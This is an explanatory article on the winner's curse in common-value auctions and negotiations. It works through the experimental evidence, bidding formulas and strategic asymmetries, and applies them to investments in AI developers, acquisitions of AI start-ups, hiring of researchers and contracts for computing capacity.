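# The winner's curse in bids for AI companies, researchers and computing capacity

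## What the winner's curse is and where it could arise in AI

The winner's curse is a kind of overpayment that occurs when several buyers compete for something whose value none of them knows for sure. The buyer with the highest estimate tends to make the highest offer, and that estimate is usually too high. A buyer who ignores this will, on average, pay too much. Three petroleum engineers first described the pattern in 1971, in bidding for offshore oil leases, and economists have since looked for it in company takeovers, book advances and baseball contracts. Artificial intelligence is a natural place to look next, partly because the sums are so large. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

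### The jar of coins

In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) demonstrated the winner's curse in auctions with 419 MBA students in twelve classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four items: 800 pennies, 160 nickels, and two lots of paper clips with a fixed cash value per clip. Every item was worth $8.00, but the students did not know this. For each item, students wrote down their best guess of its value, a range they were 90% sure contained it, and a bid, without seeing anyone else's figures. The highest bidder in each group paid their bid and received the item's value, so a winning bid of $7 earned $1 and a winning bid of $10 lost $2.

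The students' mean guess was $5.13, which is $2.87 below the true value, but the mean winning bid was $10.01 and the average winner lost $2.01. Winners lost money even though the class guessed low on average, because the winning bids came from the most optimistic students. Most students bid well below their own guesses, but these cautious students were not the ones who won.

Bazerman and Samuelson also found that students' bids depended almost entirely on their own guesses. A student whose 90% range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less, and the number of rivals, which ran from 3 to 25, made no significant difference. Both factors should have mattered a good deal, because the highest guess tends to lie further above the truth when guesses are more scattered or more people are guessing.

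The averages make the result look clearer than it is. The average winning bid exceeded $8 in 26 of the 48 auctions and fell below it in the other 22, and a few very high bids pulled the mean up. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, adds that the students had no practice and got no feedback between auctions, so inexperience could explain the losses.

Kagel and his colleagues therefore ran a stricter version. They drew the item's value at random, gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it, and showed everyone the full results after every auction. Anyone who ran out of money had to stop. Over the first nine auctions, the average winner lost $2.57, whereas correct bidding would have earned $1.90, and about 41% of the bidders went bankrupt. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes a similar experiment with managers from construction firms,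 who bid against each other for a living but did only about as well as the students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade that did not carry over to an unfamiliar game.

Practice helps, but Kagel and Levin report in *Winner's Curse* that bidders who had learned to avoid losses against a few rivals started losing money again when the group grew to seven. If that holds outside the laboratory, long experience of buying software companies does little to protect someone bidding on an AI developer for the first time.

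### Auctions, signals and two kinds of value

An auction is a sale in which fixed rules determine the winner and the price from competing bids. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, such as the jar experiment, each bidder submits one hidden bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In a second-price auction, the bids are also hidden and the highest bidder still wins, but pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the familiar kind with an auctioneer, the price rises openly until only one bidder remains.

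The kind of value bidders place on an item matters as much as the auction format. A common value is the same for every bidder, though none of them knows it exactly when bidding. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a rough diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell. The resale price will be much the same whoever cuts it, but the dealers disagree about what that price will be. A private value is particular to one bidder. The paper's example is a charity dinner with a celebrity, where how much you would enjoy the evening does not depend on what anyone else would pay. Most real assets have both kinds of value. When an energy company bids on a gas field, the amount of gas underground is a common value, while the cost of extraction depends partly on the company's own technology.

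Economists call a bidder's own imperfect estimate a signal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) gives the logic of the curse for two bidders. Write V for the common value and let each bidder's signal be V plus an error that averages zero:

s₁ = V + e₁ and s₂ = V + e₂

Before the auction, bidder 1's best estimate of V is simply s₁. Suppose both bidders follow the same rule, under which a higher signal leads to a higher bid. If bidder 1 wins, she learns that s₂ was lower than s₁, and her best estimate has to come down:

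E[V | s₁, s₂ < s₁] < s₁

The left-hand side is the value she should expect, given her own signal and the fact that she won. Winning should lower her estimate of the asset's value, but by then she can't change her bid, so she has to allow for this beforehand by asking what she would believe the asset was worth if she had already won. This doesn't apply when the value is purely private, because she learns nothing from a rival's lower bid about how much she would enjoy the dinner.

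The remedy is to bid below one's own estimate, which is called bid shading. The right amount of shading grows with the number of rivals and the spread of their estimates. However, a low bid does not prove that the bidder has corrected for the winner's curse. Bidders in a first-price auction shade even when values are purely private, because someone who bids the full value gains nothing by winning. The students who bid on the jar shaded heavily but still did not account for what they could infer from winning.

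The auction format affects how much bidders can learn from each other before the bidding ends. In an ascending auction, they see rivals drop out and can revise their estimates as the price rises. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the winner learns that the others bid less, and by how much, only when it is too late to change the bid, so the curse is a greater danger.

### Telling a curse from a bad outcome

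A buyer's profit or loss does not show whether they fell for the winner's curse. Suppose the jar holds $8. A student guesses $12, reasons that the top guess in a large group is probably far too high, and bids $8.50. She wins and loses 50 cents because her guess was so far off, though her reasoning was sound. Suppose instead that another student guesses $7, bids the full $7 without considering the other bidders, and wins because the rest of the class guessed even lower. He makes a dollar despite making the mistake behind the winner's curse.

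Economists use the term differently. Kagel complains that many theorists apply it to the gap between the naive estimate and the corrected one, even when the bidder has fully allowed for that gap. Thaler distinguishes a strong version, in which the winner loses money, from a mild one, in which the winner may still profit but by less than estimated. The failure to correct the estimate is the sense that matters for judging whether buyers are making a mistake.

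Many economists have doubted that the mistake survives outside the laboratory, since it would mean that firms with a great deal at stake keep making the same error. Thaler's reply is that rationality is an assumption of economics and nobody has demonstrated it as a fact. Even Kagel, who believes the curse is real, calls it "exceedingly difficult" to establish from market data, because the data are poor and overbidding usually has other possible explanations. A verdict against the buyers in any market therefore requires three things:

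1. The value is largely common. If the winner paid more because the asset was worth more to that particular buyer, a high price is no error.
2. The bid was not corrected for winning. Buyers who shaded properly and then met with bad luck were not cursed.
3. Average returns over many such purchases fell short of what the buyers needed. "Needed" means enough to repay the cost and risk of the money, so a small profit can still be a shortfall.

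The word "average" matters a lot in AI because a few purchases may pay for all the others. Thaler points out that most of the books publishers buy at auction might fail to earn back their advances without any winner's curse, provided that the occasional bestseller earns enough. Likewise, if someone buys twenty start-ups at the same price, and nineteen become worthless while the last returns thirty times its price, the buyer gets back one and a half times the money spent. It is therefore hard to tell from a list of failed deals whether buyers suffered the winner's curse, and harder still from a single deal.

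### Four things that buyers compete for in AI

The first market is for shares in frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Venture funds, state-backed investors and large technology companies buy these shares in private rounds, where they negotiate the price. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reportedly seeking a valuation of around $1.4 trillion in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026), but had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion by late October (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). In a public offering, banks collect orders from investors and the company then sets a single price. In both cases the value is uncertain because it depends on profits many years away, from products that mostly do not exist yet.

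Another market is the one for start-ups, where the bidders are the frontier AI companies and the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They negotiate prices privately, either for a whole company or for a licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer licenses the technology and hires the leading staff without buying the company. Sales figures are only a rough guide to what a young AI company is worth. An opinion piece in Fortune argues that the "recurring" revenue such companies report now includes one-off and usage-based contracts, and that many of them have gross margins in the low teens to twenties, compared with 70% to 80% for traditional software.

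Many of the same companies use salaries, bonuses and stock to compete for researchers. They negotiate each offer privately, and a candidate can show one company's offer to another. A researcher's value is uncertain because past work doesn't reliably predict future ideas. Bazerman and Samuelson made the same observation about baseball, where they expected the most overpaid players to be those with erratic records and many teams bidding for them.

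Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers and hyperscalers obtain much of it through long contracts with chipmakers, cloud providers and power companies. Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. The capacity's future value depends on demand for AI and on how quickly better chips make the present ones obsolete. Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, can also make prices hard to interpret. The Fortune piece gives the example of Nvidia, the chipmaker, which has invested in OpenAI and also supplies it with chips, directly or indirectly.

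### Why the logic can hold without an auction

Few of these sales are formal auctions, and there is often no deadline or rule that the highest offer must win. The argument still applies when several buyers each form their own estimate of roughly the same value and the asset tends to go to whoever will pay most. EconPort's *Winner's Curse* points out that anyone who buys a house or a business has usually outbid other people or bought what they turned down. The buyer can ask why those people would not pay more. Bazerman and Samuelson's examples include a conglomerate that beats several rival offers for a company of very uncertain value, and a baseball team whose offer a pitcher accepts after talking to ten teams.

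Shares differ a little from an auction with a single winner because many buyers win at once. Thaler cites the economist Edward Miller's argument that the investors most optimistic about a stock end up owning it, so the price can reflect their opinion more than the average one. Pessimists can push the price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, but this is rarely practical with a private company.

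Negotiation adds another danger because the seller often knows more than any buyer. Thaler describes an exercise in which a company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the true value and accept any offer that is at least that high. Most people offer between $50 and $75, reasoning that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and so $75 to them. But the owners accept an offer of $60 only when the shares are worth $60 or less to them. In those cases, the shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 a share on average. Every other positive offer also loses money on average. The founders of an AI start-up may have a similar advantage over buyers because they know which of their demonstrations work reliably.

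Other features of negotiated deals weaken the inference. A researcher may turn down the highest offer to work with particular colleagues, in which case the employer who succeeds learns less about whether its estimate was too high. A buyer who sees genuine rival offers can revise its own estimate, as bidders do in an ascending auction, although sellers have an incentive to exaggerate the competition. A buyer with no rivals cannot have won by being more optimistic than other bidders, so it only has to worry about the seller's better information.

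## How to correct a bid for the fact of winning

The correction depends mainly on how many bidders there are and how widely their estimates vary. Suppose five companies bid for an AI developer that is worth V = $10 billion to whichever buys it. None of them knows V, but each has an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within e = $3 billion of it, between $7 billion and $13 billion. The errors in their estimates are independent.

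### How far the highest signal overshoots

When points fall at random along a line, the gaps between them are equal on average. Five signals divide the $6 billion range into six gaps averaging $1 billion each, so the signals land, on average, at $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 billion. The middle one is right, but the highest is $2 billion too high. With n bidders the average gap is 2e/(n + 1), and the highest signal sits one gap below the top of the range:

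V + e − 2e/(n + 1) = V + e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If all five companies bid their signals in a first-price sealed-bid auction, on average the winner pays $12 billion and loses $2 billion. The average loss is $1 billion with two bidders and about $2.45 billion with ten. Each additional bidder increases it by less than the one before, and the loss never exceeds $3 billion because no signal is off by more than that.

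A real bidder sees only its own signal, s. If it knows nothing else about V, its best estimate, given that s is the highest of n signals, is

E[V | s is the highest] = s − e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The amount subtracted is the break-even correction, which is $2 billion with five bidders. A company that subtracts less and wins with the highest signal loses money on average. The formula assumes that the company knows nothing about the developer's value beyond its own signal. A company that already had good reason to think such developers are worth about $8 billion should subtract more from a signal of $12 billion than the formula implies.

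### Why the sealed bid should be lower still

A company that subtracts exactly $2 billion only breaks even. To make a profit it has to bid lower, although each reduction makes it less likely to win. Economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of bidding rules that no bidder could improve on by changing its own rule alone. For first-price auctions of this kind, Kagel gives the equilibrium bid as almost exactly s − e, so each company bids $3 billion below its signal. (The exact formula has another term, but it is negligible unless the signal is near the bottom of the range of possible values.)

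To see why, suppose all five companies follow this rule and one of them considers adding $10 million to its bid. It wins one auction in five, so paying $10 million more when it wins costs it an average of $2 million per auction. The higher bid also wins the few auctions in which the strongest rival's signal was up to $10 million above its own. The chance of this is $10 million divided by the $6 billion range, or 1 in 600. When two of five signals tie at the top, the developer is worth an average of $1.8 billion less than those signals. The company pays $3 billion less than its signal, so each extra win earns it an average of $1.2 billion. At a chance of 1 in 600, that adds an average of $2 million per auction, which exactly cancels the cost.

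In this equilibrium the winner pays $9 billion on average and makes an average profit of $1 billion, which equals 2e/(n + 1). The table gives the figures for different numbers of bidders.

| Bidders | Break-even correction | Further discount for profit | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.00bn | $2.00bn | s − $3bn | s |
| 5 | $2.00bn | $1.00bn | s − $3bn | s − $1.8bn |
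| 10 | $2.45bn | $0.55bn | s − $3bn | s − $2.4bn |

Adding rivals has two opposing effects on a first-price bid. Winning against nine others implies a larger overestimate, on average, than winning against one, so the break-even correction grows. But a low bid is also less likely to win against nine rivals, so the discount for profit shrinks. In this example the two changes cancel exactly, so a company that learns of five more bidders should not change its bid. If the asset's value were purely private, only the second effect would apply, and the company should bid more.

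In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a company can't get a better price by bidding lower and has to correct only for what winning implies about the asset's value. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) showed that a company should bid what the asset would be worth if the company's own signal were tied with the highest rival signal. A tie is the relevant case because a small change in the bid affects the outcome only when the top rival's bid is almost the same. In the example this bid is s − e(n − 2)/n, which falls as rivals join. With two bidders the discount is zero, since two equal signals give no reason to think either is too high. With five it is $1.8 billion, and the winner pays $9.2 billion on average.

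In this example, adding bidders still raises the average price in the first-price auction, from $8 billion with two bidders to $9 billion with five. But Bulow and Klemperer (1998) found an important set of cases in which the seller of a common-value asset can expect a higher price after excluding some potential buyers.

### What open bidding changes

Milgrom and Weber also analysed an ascending auction in which the price rises continuously, everyone sees when each rival quits, and nobody who quits can return. With the same five average signals, the company with a signal of $8 billion quits when the price reaches $8 billion, because if everyone else quit then too, their signals would also be $8 billion and the developer would be worth no more than the price.

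The other four now know the lowest signal. When errors are spread evenly, the best estimate of V is the midpoint between the lowest and highest signals, so each company stays in until the price reaches the midpoint between $8 billion and its own signal. Three quit, at $8.5 billion, $9 billion and $9.5 billion, and the company with the $12 billion signal wins at $9.5 billion. It earns $500 million, half what it would have earned in the first-price auction.

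Milgrom and Weber proved a more general ranking. They assumed that bidders' estimates are affiliated, which roughly means that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. If bidders are also risk-neutral, the average price in an ascending auction is at least as high as in a second-price auction, where it is at least as high as in a first-price auction. In the example, the prices are $9.5, $9.2 and $9 billion. They explain that watching rivals "weakens the winner's curse and leads to more aggressive bidding". Careful buyers therefore make less profit when bidding is open, though it protects careless ones.

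An ascending auction protects bidders only partly. In experiments with novices that Kagel describes, four bidders whose signals were off by up to $6 lost an average of $2.13 per first-price auction and $0.58 per ascending auction. With seven bidders, the losses were $3.85 and $1.87. Bidders behaved as if they were averaging their own signal with the signals of everyone who had quit, rather than using the midpoint rule. This gave much the same prices without their having to think about what winning implied.

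Misreading rivals can also make the winner pay too little. Rosato (2026), in *A Winner's Blessing?*, considers bidders who learn from each exit but forget that their rivals have been learning too. In his example, Ann, Bob and Carol bid for a watch each plans to resell. Suppose the watch is worth the average of their three signals, which are $12, $9 and $6. Carol quits at $6. Bob should stay until $8, the average of Carol's $6, his own $9 and the $9 signal Ann would have if she quit at the same price as him. But Bob assumes Ann is still following her original plan of quitting when the price reaches her signal. If she quit at $7.50, he would take her signal to be $7.50 and value the watch at (6 + 9 + 7.5)/3 = $7.50, so he leaves at that price. Ann wins, as she should, but pays $7.50 instead of $8.

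The effect needs at least three bidders, and Rosato shows that it can be large enough to overturn Milgrom and Weber's ranking. His result is theoretical, but he cites experiments in which people treated earlier movers' choices as if they reflected only private information. The effect doesn't change sealed bids, because bidders see no exits to misread.

### What practice cured in the laboratory

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, tested people who had already taken part in at least one common-value auction experiment. These bidders faced the same rules as the novices who lost an average of $2.57 per auction.

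In groups of three or four, winners earned an average of $4.32 per auction, compared with $7.48 at equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.54, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.82. The share of winning bids above the break-even level rose from 19% to 54%. Individual bids went up as the groups grew, so people were reacting to the competition and overlooking that a win against more rivals implies a lower value. Kagel reports that bids in second-price auctions did not change as rivals joined, although they should have fallen.

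Kagel and Levin also announced the lowest signal before some of the auctions. In theory this should raise the price, for the same reason that open bidding does, and Milgrom and Weber concluded that a seller does best by publishing everything it knows. In the small groups the price did rise, by 38% of the predicted amount. In the large groups theory predicted a rise of $1.78, but the price fell by $1.79, evidently because the announcement led the most optimistic bidders to lower their bids. A seller facing buyers who neglect the winner's curse may therefore do better by withholding information.

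The economists Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that the subjects could not lose more than their starting cash, so reckless bids might have been a sensible gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all bidders had enough cash at stake to make the gamble a bad one. In a separate experiment by Barry Lind and Charles Plott, subjects who ended in debt had to work it off by photocopying and running errands, and the results were largely the same.

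More practice removed most of the losses but not the overbidding. When bidders' estimates of the value could be off by up to $18, Kagel's most experienced bidders earned $3.37 per first-price auction in groups of four, about half the equilibrium profit of $6.77. In groups of seven they earned $0.76 out of a possible $3.86. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) notes that some of the improvement came from the worst bidders going bankrupt and dropping out.

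Bidders may also leave voluntarily. *Insights from Investigating Endogenous Entry and Self-Selection into Auctions* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon, 2026) describes an experiment by James Cox and colleagues in which people could choose a safe alternative to bidding. Those who could not bid profitably tended to choose it, and the winner's curse became much weaker. Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon see this as a reason to think that laboratory results exaggerate the problem in real markets. But laboratory bidders learned the true value within minutes, while the buyer of a company may wait years to learn what it was worth, and by then the people who set the price may have moved on.

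### Why bidders correct only part of the way

Most bidders in these experiments fell somewhere between full correction and none. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models this partial correction. A "cursed" bidder correctly predicts how often rivals will make each bid but underestimates how closely those bids depend on what they know. The size of the mistake is χ (chi), the probability, between 0 and 1, that the bidder gives to rivals' bids being unrelated to what they know. At χ = 0 the bidder corrects fully, and at χ = 1 it learns nothing from winning.

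In a second-price auction, the result is a weighted average of the corrected and uncorrected bids. For the worked example this gives

bid = s − (1 − χ) × e(n − 2)/n

Suppose every company has χ = 0.5 and so makes half the necessary correction. With three bidders, the winner pays $9.5 billion on average and makes a profit. With five, it pays $10.1 billion and loses $100 million. With ten, it pays about $10.7 billion and loses $700 million. The same mistake causes losses only in the larger auctions, which fits Kagel and Levin's experiment without assuming that people think differently in bigger groups. Eyster and Rabin proved that when estimates are distributed symmetrically, this mistake cannot cause average losses in a second-price auction with fewer than four bidders. They also showed that, under fairly mild conditions, even a slight mistake causes losses once there are enough bidders.

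Any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the experiments they analysed better than full rationality, except in one condition of one experiment. This is good evidence that people correct too little, but it does not settle why. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) offers a rival explanation, that people reason only a step or two ahead. For example, someone who assumes that rivals bid at random will not infer anything about the item's value from beating them.

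*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) raises a harder problem for both explanations. Its experiments compared an ordinary common-value auction with a strategically equivalent one in which the unknown was the probability of winning a prize. Bidders had to draw the same inference from winning the auction in both cases, but they overbid substantially only when the unknown was a value. The difference came from how they estimated the item's value, before any reasoning about rivals. If that is right, a company might gain more from improving its valuations than from teaching its negotiators about the winner's curse.

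### Language models as bidders

Language models can make the same error. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five models bid in simulated auctions, usually in groups of three, with instructions to maximise expected profit. In the common-value auctions, the item was worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder's signal of that value could be off by up to $20. The researchers measured the average gap between the actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid.

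In first-price auctions, the gap was 60.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 47.6% for people and 30.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering. In second-price auctions, it was 40.6% for GPT-4o, 18.2% for people and 14.8% for GPT-5-mini. The other three models fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini in both formats. The human figures are only a rough guide because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published averages.

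In private-value auctions, GPT-5-mini's bids were within about 1.5% of the correct ones, so it could work out how much to shade its bids against competitors. It made large errors only in common-value auctions. GPT-4o's average loss in a first-price auction rose from $2.54 with four bidders to $5.55 with seven, when no winner made a profit. GPT-4o did not improve over 15 repeated rounds, though Shah and colleagues tested this only with private values. All five models date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best current ones, so the results are a poor guide to how a company's AI system would bid today.

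### What a real bidder has to estimate

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells a bidder e or n. The bidder has to estimate how widely opinions differ, how many serious rivals there are, and how much of everyone's error comes from the same source.

The spread of bidders' estimates matters most in a sealed first-price auction, where the whole discount is proportional to it. Suppose one of the five companies thinks that errors reach only $1.5 billion and discounts its bid by that much, while the other four discount by the correct $3 billion. It will win about 45% of the time instead of 20%, and barely break even. If it thinks errors reach $4.5 billion and discounts by that much, it will win about 5% of the time and give up almost half its expected profit. If all five companies discount by only $1.5 billion, the winner loses $500 million on average.

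The textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* points out that oil companies can measure the spread from the errors in their own past estimates. A buyer of AI developers has few past purchases old enough to check. Even if a company finds a good correction, its employees may undo it. A geologist in Houston told Kagel that when his firm's bidding department started shading its bids and winning fewer leases, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill.

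Miscounting rivals matters most when there are few of them. A company with a signal of $12 billion that believes it has one rival would set its break-even limit at $11 billion, but if it really has four, the limit should be $10 billion. Going from ten bidders to twenty lowers the limit by only about $260 million. The count should include anyone who studied the asset seriously and decided not to bid, because the winner's estimate was higher than theirs too. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2022) shows that when the number of rivals is unknown, winning with a low bid can be good news, because it suggests there were few of them.

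Bidders most easily overlook the errors they all share. Suppose the five companies all rely on the same forecast of AI revenue, which could be wrong by up to $2 billion in either direction, and their own separate errors add at most $1 billion. A company learns only about the separate errors from winning, so the break-even correction falls from $2 billion to about $670 million. A company that still subtracts $2 billion, as if all the errors were independent, will rarely win. But if the shared forecast is $2 billion too high, the winner will lose about $1.7 billion on average even after correcting perfectly for having won. Close agreement among bidders is therefore weak evidence that the price is right.

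Milgrom and Weber report that in a first-price auction, a bidder whose information is also available to a rival can expect no profit, however accurate that information is. A third bidder with a less accurate but independent estimate may still make money.

All of these corrections treat the bidders as equals, which they are not if, say, one of them already owns part of the company. They also assume that good news for one bidder is good news for the rest. *Winner's bliss* (Echenique and Ho, 2026) analyses the case where good news for one bidder is bad news for another, which might arise if a start-up's chip design suits either one company's models or its rival's, but not both. Winning then suggests that the asset is worth more to the winner than the winner had estimated, so a company that lowered its bid to allow for the winner's curse would be correcting in the wrong direction.

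## How to tell whether bidders are after the same value

Bidders need to allow for the winner's curse only in the part of an asset's value that is the same for all of them, so the first step in judging a bid is to separate this common value from the private value, which differs from bidder to bidder.

A definition in Bulow and Klemperer's *Prices and the Winner's Curse* (1998) suggests how to do this. Imagine that the bidders pooled everything they knew. Any difference that remained between their valuations would be private value, so the asset's worth to bidder i is

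Vᵢ = C + Pᵢ

where C is the common value and Pᵢ is bidder i's private value. Suppose a software company thinks a start-up is worth $10 billion on its own, and expects to save another $3 billion by merging the two sales teams. Only the $10 billion needs correcting for the fact of winning. The company could be wrong about the $3 billion too, but its rivals' lower bids contain no information about its own sales team.

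An outsider who treats the whole $13 billion as common value will infer a winner's curse that may not exist. The opposite mistake, treating common value as private, is probably easier to make, because a buyer who has paid too much can nearly always attribute the excess to "strategic fit".

### Four AI assets

An hour of standard chip time is close to a commodity. If the hour is available today and buyers can look up the rental price, they are unlikely to misjudge its value by much, so there is little risk of a winner's curse even though the value is common. The risk is greater for hours several years ahead, because every buyer has to guess the demand for AI and when better chips will arrive. Buyers also differ in how well their software runs on the chip, how steadily they can keep it busy, and how much money they would lose from a delay. An active rental market makes these differences matter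 less. A developer that would gain $10 from an hour has no reason to pay more than $3 if others rent out the same hour for $3, and a developer that would gain only $1 can rent its hour to someone else.

Almost all of the value of a minority stake in a frontier AI company is common to every bidder. Bulow and Klemperer suggest that financial assets held by investors without control may be the best example of common value, since a share pays the same to whoever owns it. Investors share the same uncertainty about the company's future profits and about how many new shares it will issue before those profits arrive. They differ in their taxes, how long they can wait, and how much of their other wealth depends on AI. A much bigger difference is that some investors are also the company's suppliers.

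Bidders for a coding start-up are only partly after the same value. All of them are uncertain whether its customers will stay when better models appear, and how much profit it will make after paying for computing. But a buyer that already sells a rival coding product might also move those customers onto its own model, end a price war, or keep the start-up away from a competitor. A financial fund gets none of these benefits. The value of keeping the start-up from a competitor depends on who the competitor is, so two close rivals could each bid far more than it would ever earn for either of them without making a forecasting error.

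Employers bidding for a senior researcher are all uncertain about how good the person's next ideas will be and how much of the past work depended on colleagues. They differ mainly in scale. A method that cuts computing costs by 1% saves $200 million a year for a company that spends $20 billion on computing, but only $10 million for one that spends $1 billion, so the larger company can sensibly offer far more. But scale also magnifies the shared uncertainty. If the saving is only 0.5%, the larger company has overestimated it by $100 million a year. The current employer has watched the researcher work, so its refusal to match an offer is a stronger sign that the offer is too high than a refusal from another outsider.

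### The wallet game

A small private advantage can have a surprisingly large effect on the price of something that is otherwise worth the same to every bidder. *Auctions with almost common values* (Klemperer, 1998) illustrates this with a classroom exercise called the wallet game. A man and a woman each look inside their own wallet, then bid in an ascending auction for the total amount in both. Suppose each wallet is equally likely to hold anything from $0 to $100, and that his holds $40 and hers holds $70.

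Suppose a man with $40 in his wallet bids against a woman with $70 in hers, and the winner gets the total in both wallets. If neither has an advantage, each should stay in until the price reaches twice the amount in their own wallet. He reasons that if she quits at $80, she must also have $40, so the total is exactly $80. If she quits at any higher price, the total will be less than he has to pay. He therefore leaves at $80, and she gets $110 for $80. Over many such games, the average price is about $67.

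Now suppose both of them know that she will receive an extra $1 if she wins. At any price where he would just break even, she would still make a dollar, so she stays in a little longer. If she quits at a given price, her wallet must now hold less than it would have before, so he has to quit sooner. This makes it safer for her to stay even longer, and so on until he quits at about $40, as if her wallet were empty. She gets $111 for about $40. Levin and Kagel (2003) explain in *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited* that the advantaged bidder now wins every time, however small the advantage. The average price falls by about a quarter, to roughly $50, although the prize is slightly more valuable.

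*What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2000) sees the same logic in the 1995 sale of a mobile-phone licence for Los Angeles. Pacific Telephone had a well-known brand there and a database of potential customers. It announced that "if somebody takes California away from us, they'll never make any money", and hired a prominent auction theorist to give seminars on the winner's curse to the rest of the industry. It won the licence for $26 per resident. Licences in Chicago sold for $31, although most commentators thought Los Angeles was the better market.

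The cost of bidding can keep rivals out. When Glaxo offered £9 billion for the drug company Wellcome in 1995, Zeneca was reportedly willing to pay about £10 billion if it could be sure of winning, and Roche considered £11 billion. Neither made an offer, because bidding would have cost tens of millions and Glaxo had let it be known that it would almost certainly outbid them. An AI start-up with one obvious buyer could sell cheaply for the same reason, so a lack of other offers doesn't show that nobody else thought it was worth much.

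But the extreme version of this result is fragile. Levin and Kagel show that in a second-price wallet game with two or more ordinary bidders, a tiny advantage has only a tiny effect. An ordinary bidder's closest competitor may then be another ordinary bidder, and beating that bidder is less bad news about the item's value. Umbhauer (2015), in *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria*, found that other equilibria exist even with two bidders.

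People in the laboratory did not withdraw as the theory predicts, either. In *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs*, Avery and Kagel (1997) ran two-person auctions in which each signal was between $1 and $4 and one bidder had a known advantage of $1. For the same signal, the advantaged bidder should have bid at least $3 more than the disadvantaged one. The actual gap was slightly above $1, and the disadvantaged bidders lost money on average because they bid too much. If people in companies behave similarly, the buyer most at risk is one that has no special use for a start-up but outbids a company that does.

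### Bidders that already own a stake

A toehold, which is a stake the bidder already owns in the company it is trying to buy, can have the same effect as a small private advantage. A bidder with a 10% toehold pays only for the other 90% if it wins, and sells its 10% to the winner if it loses. Pushing the price up by $1 billion before losing would earn it an extra $100 million.

*Toeholds and Takeovers* (Bulow, Huang and Klemperer, 1998) analyzes an ascending auction for a common-value company between two bidders who already own stakes in it. The bidder with the larger stake bids more aggressively. If it quits anyway, its information about the company's value must have been quite unfavorable, so its rival has more reason to fear winning and bids less. That reduces the larger owner's risk of the curse, which lets it bid even more aggressively.

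In Bulow and colleagues' model, each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to its stake, so an owner of 5% beats an owner of 1% five times out of six. A bidder with no stake never beats one that has a stake. They describe some of these results as quantitatively implausible, because real targets also have private value. In the wallet game, their formula gives an average price of about $63 when the stakes are 5% and 1%, and about $71 when each bidder owns 3%. The seller therefore gets less when the stakes are unequal, and could even gain by letting the smaller owner buy more shares cheaply.

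A bidder that already owns a stake in a company may deliberately risk overpaying for it, because the same strategy earns the bidder money when it loses the auction. A loss on the purchase is therefore not evidence that the bidder made a mistake. The tactic may be less useful in practice than in theory. Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn (2008) found in *Merger negotiations and the toehold puzzle* that bidders rarely buy a stake before trying to take control of a company, and argue that buying one antagonises some targets.

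### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them computing capacity. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Microsoft's in OpenAI at about $13 billion. Both companies bought minority stakes, so the takeover model does not apply directly, but an investor that also sells computing capacity to the developer can still have two reasons to pay more than a fund would.

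An investor that already owns part of an AI developer loses less by overpaying for newly issued shares, because the excess benefits the existing shareholders. If it owns 15% of the developer, it gets back 15 cents of each dollar it overpays.

The other is profit on sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $6 billion of it on the cloud company's computing. If that computing costs $3.6 billion to provide, the cloud company makes $2.4 billion that a pension fund would not. It could pay $10 billion for shares worth $7.6 billion and still break even. But the investment adds no profit on sales if the developer would have bought the computing anyway, or if another customer was waiting to buy it at the same price. This motive should therefore be weakest when computing is scarce.

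A supplier-investor may also bid for something the developer is selling, such as the right to distribute its models. Klemperer describes a close parallel in English football. The broadcaster BSkyB tried to buy Manchester United, a club that received 7% of the league's television revenue. BSkyB would then have collected 7% of the price of the broadcasting rights whoever won them, giving it a reason to bid harder and its rivals a reason to back off. The British government blocked the purchase largely for this reason.

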